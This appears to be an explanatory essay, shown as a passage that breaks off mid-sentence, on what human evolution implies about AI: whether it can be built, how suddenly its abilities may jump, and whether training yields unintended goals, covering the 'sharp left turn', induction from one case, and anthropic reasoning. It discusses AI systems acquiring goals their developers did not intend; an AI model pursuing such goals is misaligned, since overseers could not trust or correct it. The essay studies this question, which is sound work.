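# Reasoning about AI from human evolution, the only known case of general intelligence arising

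## What is the single case, and which arguments about AI rest on it?

Humans evolved from African apes by natural selection and became generally intelligent in the process. General intelligence, as writers on AI use the term, is the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields, including fields that played no part in how the learner was formed. For example, some humans are good at orbital mechanics, though skill at it never helped their ancestors leave more children. Nobody has observed this kind of intelligence arise anywhere else in nature. Since at least the 1970s, people forecasting AI have drawn on human evolution to judge whether anyone could build a generally intelligent machine, and later to judge how suddenly its abilities would grow and what goals it would end up with. Here, "the human case" means the evolution of humans by natural selection, taken as the one observed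 instance of general intelligence arising and acquiring goals.

### Genomes, brains and culture

An optimizer is a process that searches among possibilities for those that score well on some measure. Natural selection loosely fits this definition. Genomes vary through mutation and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and the variants whose carriers leave more copies become more common. The measure is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. A child carries any given gene of its parent with probability one half, and a niece carries any given gene of her aunt with probability one quarter, so two nieces who survive because of their aunt's help count as much as one extra child of her own.

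Nobody computes this fitness score, and nothing in nature aims at it. For that reason, the essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls the common statement that evolution optimized humans for fitness a technically incorrect shorthand. Most of the literature uses the shorthand anyway, which does little harm as long as readers remember that "fitness" describes which genes spread, not a goal that a designer set.

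Selection changes genomes, and a genome affects the world only through the body it builds. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that the brain has a little under a hundred billion neurons. Each neuron has a great many connections, so the genome is too small to list them all. It works more like a procedure for building a brain that can learn and that has some innate drives, such as hunger, a liking for sweet things, sexual desire and attachment to one's children.

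The brain then does most of the filling-in through within-lifetime learning, which is what one brain learns between birth and death, as opposed to what selection changes in the genome. Some of this learning is guided by the drives (a child who tastes honey will look for more of it), and the rest comes from experience of the world. Almost none of it gets back into the genome, so a blacksmith's daughter is born knowing nothing about iron. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope describes this as one learning process wrapped around another. Each brain starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps for every single step of selection, and what it learned is lost when it dies.

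Culture preserves some of the learning that would otherwise be lost when a person dies. People pass on what they know through speech, imitation and writing, so a newcomer can start near where predecessors left off. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, remarks in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that humanity reached the Moon without first going through many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. The astronauts' genes differed little from those of Ice Age hunters, but people had accumulated far more engineering knowledge to teach one another.

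These processes run at very different speeds, so they can diverge. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of taste buds, which are adapted to a life of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit but now operate in a world of cheap chocolate. Machine-learning researchers would call this distribution shift, meaning that a system acts in situations different from those that shaped it. Contraception is another example, with a more direct effect on reproduction. Sexual desire used to lead to children often enough that genes could spread without people wanting genetic descendants for their own sake, and then people invented ways to have sex without having children.

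### From the chimpanzee split to the pill

The dates matter mainly for the relative lengths of time between them. The table assumes 25 years per generation throughout, which is crude for the early entries but good enough to show roughly how many generations of selection separated one event from the next.

| Roughly when | What happened | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years ago | The human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 240,000 |
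| 3 million years ago | Oldest known stone tools; brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's | 120,000 |
| 300,000 years ago | Earliest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, with brains around three times the size of a chimpanzee's | 12,000 |
| 50,000 years ago | Ornaments, bone tools and painting become common in the archaeological record | 2,000 |
| 12,000 years ago | Farming begins | 480 |
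| 5,000 years ago | Writing | 200 |
| 1960s | The contraceptive pill goes on sale; astronauts walk on the Moon | 2 or 3 |

The date in the top line, for the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, is the least settled. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while a review, *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, collects other estimates from 5 million to 10.6 million years. The difference hardly matters for arguments about AI, since even 5 million years is 200,000 generations.

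The starting point matters more. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a much shorter chronology. He places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year "takeoff" of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, with contraception arriving in a quick burst near the end. His date for farming agrees with the table to within a couple of thousand years. But counting from the first *Homo sapiens* fossils makes the same takeoff six times as long, and counting from the first stone tools makes it sixty times as long. Selection continued after farming began, and the ability to digest milk in adulthood, for instance, spread among herding peoples. But a few hundred generations is not much time to rebuild a drive, and the pill has been around for two or three generations.

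### How engineers train an AI

The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first set the weights more or less at random. They then run a passage of text through the network, which assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and compare these probabilities with the actual next word. They usually measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. The error is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten, and about 0.1 if it was nine in ten.

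For every weight, calculus gives the slope of the error, which is to say how much the error would rise or fall if that one number changed slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers, each of which reduces a measured error. Repeated over trillions of words, it turns random numbers into a system that predicts text well, which a system can hardly do without learning grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

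Engineers then train the model further on rewards. They set it a task and let it make several attempts, and each attempt is scored. The score may come from people who compare answers, from another network trained to imitate their judgments, or from a program that checks whether some code runs or a proof is valid. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The adjustments are again small steps along a slope, but they now favour high-scoring actions instead of correct guesses about text.

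Engineers choose the texts, tasks and scoring for training and get whatever weights happen to score well, without anyone writing a goal into them. Much of the debate depends on this resemblance to natural selection. The outer optimizer is the process that shapes a system, such as natural selection or AI training. An inner optimizer is a system shaped by such a process that itself searches for ways to reach goals. A human planning a harvest is one, and a trained network might be. Alignment is agreement between the goals a system pursues and the goals its makers intended. By extension, people describe humans as aligned or misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness, although nobody intended humans to pursue it.

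Unlike natural selection, gradient descent adjusts the working network directly, changing every weight at every step. Selection changes a genome once a generation, and the genome then builds a brain that still has nearly everything to learn. Pope thinks this difference is decisive, because engineers do not train AIs by running an outer search over learners that each begin from nothing. He considers it far from obvious that training an AI corresponds to the evolution of a species rather than to something more like learning within one brain.

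### What people infer from the case

The oldest inference is that AI is possible, and perhaps not far off. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom quote the passage and trace it to his *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea into an argument with two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do so without foresight, then people, who have some, can do it too, within centuries if nothing stops them.

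A second inference concerns how fast AI will improve. Soares argues that the abilities of living things increased sharply when humans arrived. With machines, people now surpass every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He thinks AI systems will likewise, at some point, begin to work very well in fields far from their training. Yudkowsky also expects fast gains, because he thinks a fairly simple core structure underlies all complicated thinking, so a system that acquires it becomes capable in many fields at once.

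Some arguments about an AI's goals also rest on the human case. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection scored human ancestors strictly on one simple measure, fitness, and still did not produce creatures that pursue it. He expects that training an AI hard on some measure will likewise fail to produce an AI that wants that measure. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims. The modest one is that people regularly give up fitness for other things, such as art and good food, and the contested one is that an AI would make a poor future if it valued goodness only in the way people value fitness.

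Soares combines the inferences about speed and goals into one prediction, the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general but its alignment fails to carry over. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines it similarly. Soares illustrates it with an ape that eats because it is hungry and mates because it feels good. The ape's descendants become clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they invent condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

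How far each inference from human evolution applies to AI depends on the probability that AI development shares the mechanism that produced the outcome in humans. We can call this probability the inference's relevance weight, and it can differ between inferences. For example, someone might think it is high for the claim about goals and low for the claim about speed.

### Why the count is one

Yudkowsky calls human evolution "the only case we know about" and "our one data point". Taken alone, the phrases sound like an odd thing to say about a species with eight billion members, but he is specific about what he is counting: observed cases of an outer optimization process producing an inner general intelligence. In statistical language, he has picked a narrow reference class, the set of cases that someone treats as similar enough to the one in question to serve as evidence about it. He distrusts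 people who widen the class, because the examples they bring in never featured the phenomenon at issue. (He was writing in 2022, and whether today's AI systems amount to a second case is now a dispute in its own right.)

The eight billion people alive today do not add cases on this way of counting, because they share recent ancestors, nearly all of their genome and the same basic drives. A worldwide liking for sugar is therefore one fact about selection, observed many times. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, but this is evidence of what humans tend to do once they exist, and it reveals very little about how often selection produces such creatures. Neanderthals come closer to a second case. Their brains were as large as ours, but they inherited much of that size from ancestors they shared with us, so they are at best a partial repeat. The count depends on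 the question, though, and someone studying how a brain with given drives comes to hold particular values has billions of lives to examine.

The absence of a second known case is partly a discovery. *Evolution Solved Alignment* observes that people might have found themselves in a world full of archaeological traces of other species that had reached human-like technology. There had to be at least one case, though, because someone has to exist to do the counting. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life produced human-level intelligence, every civilisation that evolved would find that its own planet had.

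Writers on AI do not usually count crows and octopuses as further cases, because their abilities stop well short of the human range and the arguments are about what happened beyond that point. Both animals learn, remember and use tools, although the crow's line parted from ours about 300 million years ago and the octopus's much earlier, at some wormlike ancestor. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to do so. Still, we can't safely assume that a crow's brain is a human brain at an earlier stage. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess and still contain nothing that could be built up into a general intelligence.

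Humans may themselves have distorted the count of species that reach human-level intelligence. People drove many species to extinction, probably including the other hominids, and took over the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually does this, most such species will find no equals, even on planets where a second one would have evolved easily.

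## How much can be inferred from one case?

### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

People use a single case to argue that something is possible, to estimate how often it happens, and to identify the mechanism behind it. Arguments from human evolution often move between these claims, although one case supports some of them much better than others.

One case is enough to show that something is possible. The existence of humans shows that a process without foresight can produce a generally intelligent creature, and that such a creature can want things other than the measure that selection applied to its ancestors. Even critics of the argument from evolution usually concede this. The blog post *the evolution argument sucks* accepts that when a process selects things by some criterion, those things may have goals other than satisfying that criterion as well as possible. Its author thinks human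 evolution can't support a much stronger conclusion.

Estimating how often general intelligence arises takes more evidence than showing that it can. Meeting a lottery winner shows that people can win, but working out the odds also requires knowing about the losing tickets. We have almost no record of the equivalent for general intelligence, which would be cases where it could have arisen but didn't. Worse, any species that counts the successes will find at least one, itself, however rare success is.

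How much one case can teach us about a mechanism depends on how well people already understand it. In July 1945, American physicists exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico, and about three weeks later the US Army Air Forces dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki. One test was enough because the physicists already understood the chain reaction and mainly needed to check that their way of setting it off worked. They trusted the simpler uranium bomb, used on Hiroshima, without a full test. By contrast, life began at least once on Earth, but nobody knows the steps, so biologists can't tell from that one case how readily it would begin elsewhere.

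The human case falls somewhere between the bomb and the origin of life. Biologists understand natural selection well and know a fair amount about how genes build brains, but they still disagree about why the human lineage became so much cleverer than its relatives.

### Bismuth, wax and crows

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked in *A System of Logic* (1843) why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. When a careful chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, other chemists assume that every sample will have them. They might repeat the experiment, but only to check for a mistake. But although people had seen black crows throughout history, Mill thought those sightings could not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in an unexplored region. Europeans had already been wrong to conclude that all swans were white.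 Anyone who could explain the difference between the two cases, Mill wrote, "has solved the problem of induction", which is the problem of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Mill held that we can trust a run of cases without exceptions only if we have some reason to think we would have heard of any exceptions. We have no such reason in the case of general intelligences. If creatures on a distant planet were as clever as humans and devoted themselves single-mindedly to spreading their genes, we would not know about them.

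The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, gives an answer to Mill's question. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The inferences have the same form, but chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, often after measurements on only a few samples, and nobody should rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so the next sample may be a different mixture.

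Norton concludes that an inductive inference is justified by facts about its subject, never by its form alone. He calls such a fact the inference's material postulate and sums up his view as "All induction is local". Philosophers who have tried to rescue the general rule (some As are Bs, so all As are Bs) by restricting it to uniform groups cannot explain what "uniform" means without mentioning particular facts about bismuth or wax, unless they define it circularly as "the sort of group for which the rule works". The justifying fact may have exceptions. For example, samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point, but sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

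New facts can also change what people may infer from a failure. Norton mentions that chemists long failed to turn lead into gold and inorganic matter into organic matter. Before there was a theory to explain them, the two failures looked much the same. Chemists eventually learned that no chemical method would ever make gold from lead, whereas making organic matter only required the right method.

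A common inference from human evolution starts from the fact that natural selection did not produce creatures that pursue inclusive genetic fitness. That failure alone doesn't settle whether AI developers will fail in a similar way. Settling it would take a general fact about optimizers, comparable to the chemist's knowledge that samples of an element behave alike. One such fact would be that all searches for high-scoring systems produce systems that pursue something other than the score. Nobody has established a fact like this, or shown that optimizers vary as much as waxes do.

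The philosopher William Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, agrees with Thomas Kelly that the natural way to challenge Norton's theory is to find an inference that seems reasonable even though the person making it knows no relevant local facts. Richard Dawid claims to have constructed one by adapting Norton's thought experiment about a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to start rolling at any moment but assign no probabilities to when it will. Peden defends Norton against Dawid. The dispute has little bearing on the human case, because the people who argue about that case have plenty of background facts from biology and machine learning. They disagree about which of those facts matter.

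### One success in numbers

Probability theory makes it possible to see how much the background assumptions contribute. Suppose that whenever an optimizer produces a general intelligence, there is some fixed chance, p, that the result has a certain property, such as wanting something other than the measure it was selected on. Nobody knows p. Someone who considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely has a uniform prior, where "prior" means the beliefs a person holds before seeing the evidence. For this person, the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, gives the chance that the next case will have the property:

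chance for the next case = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next case will be a success is 1/2 before any cases are observed and 2/3 after one success in one case.

The rule shifts belief towards the values of p that made the success more likely. A success is twice as likely if p is 0.8 as if p is 0.4, so after one success 0.8 becomes twice as credible as 0.4. The credibility of each value becomes proportional to the value itself, so the probability density changes from 1 to 2p and the average of p becomes 2/3. The probability that p lies below x is then x², which equals 0.05 when x is about 0.22. After one success, this person can be 95% confident only that the property turns up in more than about 22% of cases, and must still allow a one in four chance that it turns up in fewer than half.

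A different prior gives a different answer. Someone who thought the property rare, as if they had already seen one success and nine failures, would raise their estimate from 0.10 to 0.18 after the one case.

A chemist with a new element is fairly sure that either all samples melt at a given temperature or none do. To represent a moderate version of her view, we can give "always" and "never" a prior probability of 0.25 each and spread the remaining 0.5 evenly over every value of p, the chance that a sample melts. Suppose the first sample melts. The probability of that result is 1 under "always", 0 under "never" and 0.5 under the even spread. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so "always" and the even spread now have a probability of 0.5 each. After one success, the chance that the next sample melts is 1 under "always" and 2/3 under the even spread, so the overall prediction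 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

If she puts 90% of her prior on "all cases are alike", the same steps give 0.97. The right-hand column of the table shows how many successes in a row someone with a uniform prior would need to see to make the same prediction.

| Prior probability that all cases are alike | Chance for the next case after one success | Successes in a row needed with a uniform prior |
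|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 28 |

So a person who is already 90% sure that all cases are alike learns as much from one success as an agnostic learns from 28. The extra confidence comes from the assumption of uniformity, and the one case does nothing to support that assumption. In the worked example, the probability that all cases are alike was 50% before the observation and is still 50% afterwards, because the first success was equally likely either way. Only a second case can start to test it. Another success would raise the 50% to 60%, and a failure would reduce it to zero. (This assumes that the second case is independent of the first.)

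Norton makes a similar complaint about probabilistic theories of evidence in general, which can't give any answer without a prior. He finds it curious that a "mythical" distribution, formed before any evidence, should decide how all later evidence changes people's beliefs. For example, how strongly a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on how many white swans we would expect if the claim were false. For bismuth, chemistry supplies a good reason to give uniformity a probability of 90% or more. People who reason from humans to AI also need a basis for their probability, and it has to come from something other than the human case.

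### The relevance weight

These calculations assume that AI development is another case of the same kind, which many critics deny. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist named Doomimir promises empirical evidence that aligning AI will be hard, then brings up the evolution of human intelligence. His opponent, Simplicia, grimaces at the audience because she had expected evidence about AI, not the usual analogy to another field.

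They could treat this as a question of degree. With r standing for the relevance weight, the prediction for AI is a weighted average:

prediction = r × q + (1 − r) × b

Here q is the probability of the outcome if AI development shares the mechanism that produced it in humans, and b is the estimate a person would make without the human case. (The formula assumes that someone who found out that the mechanism was not shared would simply go back to b.)

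Suppose the outcome is that an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend and, for illustration, that q is 0.9 and b is 0.3. Someone who sets r at 0.8 gets a probability of 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, while someone who sets r at 0.05 gets 0.045 + 0.285 = 0.33. They might differ this much even if they agreed on all the facts of human evolution.

Pope sets r close to zero on whether AI abilities will jump suddenly. He argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human abilities jumped for reasons specific to evolution. Yudkowsky's r is evidently high, since in the list he wrote for MIRI he expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does under both natural selection and gradient descent.

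The formula can also be written as b + r × (q − b), where the second term is how far the human case moves the estimate. If r is 0.05 and b is 0.3, even q = 1 would raise the prediction only to 0.335, so there is little point in debating the fine details of the human case with someone whose r is that low.

The human case also makes no difference if q and b are equal, and people on opposite sides of the debate have more or less argued that they are. In the comments on *the evolution argument sucks*, one reader argues for worrying about AI without relying on evolution. Training a large system until its error is low does not reveal how it achieves that low error, so nobody can say with much confidence how it will behave in situations unlike its training. The reader treats evolution as evidence for this argument, perhaps the central example, but not as part of the argument itself. On this view,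 most of the worry is already in b.

The post makes a similar point using casualty estimates for wars. The average over all past wars may be a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about a particular war, but once we have direct evidence about that war, it far outweighs the average. According to the post, a broad analogy with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but evidence from real AI systems, even if poor, is now much better. Direct evidence of this kind affects both q and b. As it builds up, the two should move closer together, until the value of r hardly matters.

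In practice, b is hard to estimate because it should exclude the human case, and many people who write about AI risk heard the story of evolution and contraception early on. If that story has already raised their general estimate of how likely things are to go wrong, they count it twice, once in b and again in q.

### Choosing the lesson afterwards

Estimating r requires identifying the mechanism in the human case, and one case has too many features to choose from. Humans have hands, sleep at night, live in groups, reproduce sexually, care for their young for years, and evolved in Africa while the climate was changing. Any or none of these might have been necessary for general intelligence. With only ten such features, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of necessary features, including the empty set. Finding a second general intelligence that lacked five of the ten would rule out those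 five and leave only 32 possible sets.

Mill's method for finding causes depends on comparing cases. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *inductive science*, the investigator assumes that a type of event has uniform causes, lists the possible ones, and eliminates candidates by comparing cases. With only one success, the investigator cannot eliminate candidates this way.

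The same trouble arises with the process that shaped humans. It is true that a search process scored creatures on one measure and the creatures came to want other things. This description covers AI training as well. It is also true that a search process that could only adjust a genome of about 750 megabytes, and had to leave each brain to learn nearly everything for itself, ended up with creatures that wanted other things. AI training doesn't fit this second description. Both descriptions match the human case perfectly, so the human case gives no reason to prefer either. (People even dispute how to describe the outcome: *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as one of evolution's great successes, because there are so many of them.)

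Mill thought that an inference from known cases to one unknown case is sound only if it would hold for every case that fits the same description. By this test, someone who infers from humans to AI because some process scored and selected both should be willing to draw the same inference about everything else selected that way, whether or not it is intelligent. If they are not, they have a narrower description in mind and should say what it is.

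The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious the problem is. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". W. V. Quine replied that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton agrees that the difference matters, but says that scientists rely on their best current theories to identify natural kinds and have no general rule for doing so. He says the same about fitting curves to data. Astronomers plot a planet's position against time rather than the observer's middle initial because they already know what sort of thing affects planets.

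Nobody has a settled theory of how optimizers produce goals, so people can pick the lesson from human evolution that suits them. A pessimist can cite contraception as evidence that humans departed from what evolution selected for, while an optimist can cite parents' love for their children as evidence that they kept to it. If each would have found a suitable lesson however humans had turned out, then finding one is equally likely whether the lesson is true or false, so it is not evidence for the lesson.

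A theory stated in advance limits this freedom because it specifies which features matter and rules out some outcomes, so the case could have counted against it. Yudkowsky claims to have more than an analogy. Right after calling human evolution the only case we know about, he adds that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again. Roughly, he argues that a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and the outer optimizer corrects it. But a system with the wrong goals may score as well as one with the right goals while conditions stay close to those in training, so nothing corrects it. This argument doesn't depend on hands, Africa or DNA. If it is right, it justifies using the broad description.

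The human case can then count in favour of the theory, though by less than one might expect. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the human outcome had a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Knowing how humans turned out should raise the 50% to 64%. This increase depends on the outcome being less likely under the rival explanation. Pope traces the human outcome to peculiarities of evolution, such as each new brain having to learn from scratch. If his account makes the outcome just as probable as Yudkowsky's does, the human case does not change the odds between them.

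Both men knew how humans had turned out before they wrote their theories, so neither theory was a prediction of the human case. But the theories also lead to different expectations about AI systems, and some of the results for AI were not yet known when they wrote.

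## Does the fact that we evolved show that AI can be built?

Humans show that general intelligence is possible. Whether engineers could build one, and do it within a time that anyone cares about, is a further question. Chalmers gives the best-known argument that they could:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
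3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which relies on people having the foresight that natural selection lacked.

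One objection is that evolution may have had advantages that engineers will lack, such as supernatural help, a history too complicated to copy, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise harder to deny, and anyone who suspects a miracle or extraordinary luck has to deny the first, which he still finds plausible. Most scientists would agree with him about miracles, but luck is harder to rule out, because it isn't obvious how the members of a lucky species would find out that they had been lucky.

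Shulman and Bostrom give luck a premise of its own. They call their first version the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

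"Non-hard" means that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the opposite scenario, called Hard Intelligence, it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10^1000 of those planets.

They accept the first and last premises. The third premise needs a reason to think that engineers can match evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation, and he treats the difficulty for evolution as an upper limit on the difficulty for people. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the argument. Anyone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution wouldn't need the argument.

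Their second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and specifies a method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many varied copies of its candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. If computers become fast enough to repeat all the selection that led to humans within a human timescale, then running such a program should produce something comparable to a human mind. This version doesn't rely on clever engineers, but it requires a huge amount of computing. If intelligence is hard to evolve, it requires far more, because engineers might have to rerun the histories of a great many planets before one produced intelligence.

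Both versions therefore depend on premise 2, that intelligence was not very hard to evolve.

### What a lucky species would see

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would most likely live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it isn't. Shulman points out that the same reasoning fails for intelligence, because everyone who asks about intelligence lives on a planet where it evolved, however rare it is.

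How much this observation selection effect weakens premise 2 depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a story called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this but can't see the other rooms, and you discover that yours is one of the first ten. How did the coin land?

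According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, here everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone is in one of the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times more probable under heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

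The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the extra principle that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times more likely than heads. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

| | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after seeing it |
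|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Suppose someone applies SSA to evolution, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. Everyone in that class will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or not. The observation is equally probable either way, so it gives them no reason to change their view of premise 2.

If the same person also accepts SIA, they multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers like us that it predicts. There are about 10^1000 times as many such observers if intelligence is easy to evolve, so the odds of easy over hard intelligence rise by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom write that even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence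 is not hard to evolve.

Such a strong conclusion about biology is suspicious when it rests on almost no biological evidence. SIA has other suspicious consequences. For example, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, be certain that they live in one.

SIA also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers who see what we see. We see that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, and older ones might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore points to a middling difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several billion years and arises fairly reliably. It also favours explanations of the empty sky that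 apply after intelligence evolves, such as the impossibility of travel between stars or a tendency of civilisations to destroy themselves. These conclusions support the argument that AI can be built, but they also suggest worse prospects for civilisations like ours.

SSA has a different weakness because its answer depends on the reference class you choose. In the coin story, if you count only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class.

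Someone who accepts SIA can more or less stop here and grant premise 2. Everyone else has to look at the biology.

### Octopuses, corvids and elephants

Under SSA, observers are bound to find that intelligence and everything it required evolved once in their own ancestry, but they need not find that any of it evolved again on another branch of the tree of life. The selection effect therefore can't explain convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability.

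The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Earthworms also descend from it. Yet Shulman and Bostrom report that octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and that they remember, use tools and communicate by sight. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, teach each other how to use them, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors, which puts them roughly level with the non-human great apes.

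These animals rule out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, and divides that 60% equally between three stretches of history: before nervous systems, from the first nervous systems to animals like crows, and from animals like crows to humans. If convergent evolution rules out extreme difficulty in the middle stretch, its 20 points drop out. Extreme difficulty then has 40 of the remaining 80 points, so its probability falls from 60% to 50%. The drop would be larger if the person had assigned most of the 60% to the middle stretch.

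Even this assumes that evolution could have extended a crow's or an octopus's kind of cleverness to the human level. That cleverness may be like a chess program's, which can improve greatly without becoming general intelligence.

The animals may also have benefited from the same luck we did. They all live on the same planet, with the same geology and the same Sun, and they all inherited neurons from that same worm. Eyes evolved many times and in very different forms, but in every lineage they use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in the common ancestor of all animals with eyes. The worm might similarly have had some obscure feature that later made large, clever brains possible, and that feature might have been extremely unlikely to arise.

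No other surviving animal has evolved all the way to human-level intelligence. This isn't strong evidence that the last stage is hard, since humans may have kept other species from completing it. But it means we have no examples of convergent evolution to show that the last stage is easy.

### Picking locks against the clock

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that evolution typically needs far longer than the lifetime of a star to produce intelligence. The Earth was about 4.5 billion years old when humans appeared, and Carter took its habitable period to be about 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. He could think of no reason why the time evolution typically needs should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was much more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. It is therefore probably far longer,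 which means that most planets like Earth run out of time before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it has to do so before the habitable period ends, and it will often do so late in that period.

This counts against premise 2, at least if the premise means that most planets with life produce intelligence. But the same model also limits how many lucky events there can have been. Carter assumed that evolution had to pass through a series of steps in a fixed order. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

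The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour in total to pick five locks by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more such dial, so the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about people who succeed. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks clearly took less time, but the other three took about equally long, although they differ in difficulty by a factor of a hundred. If we replaced the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average, its time in the rare successes would still be around 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

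The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose a hard step takes *a* years on average, which is much longer than the time *t* available. The chance that it happens by time *t* is then about *t*/*a*. For *n* hard steps in a row, the chance of finishing by time *t* is proportional to *t*^n. Now consider only the planets that finish within their habitable period, t_0. The share of them that had already finished by some earlier time, t_e, is

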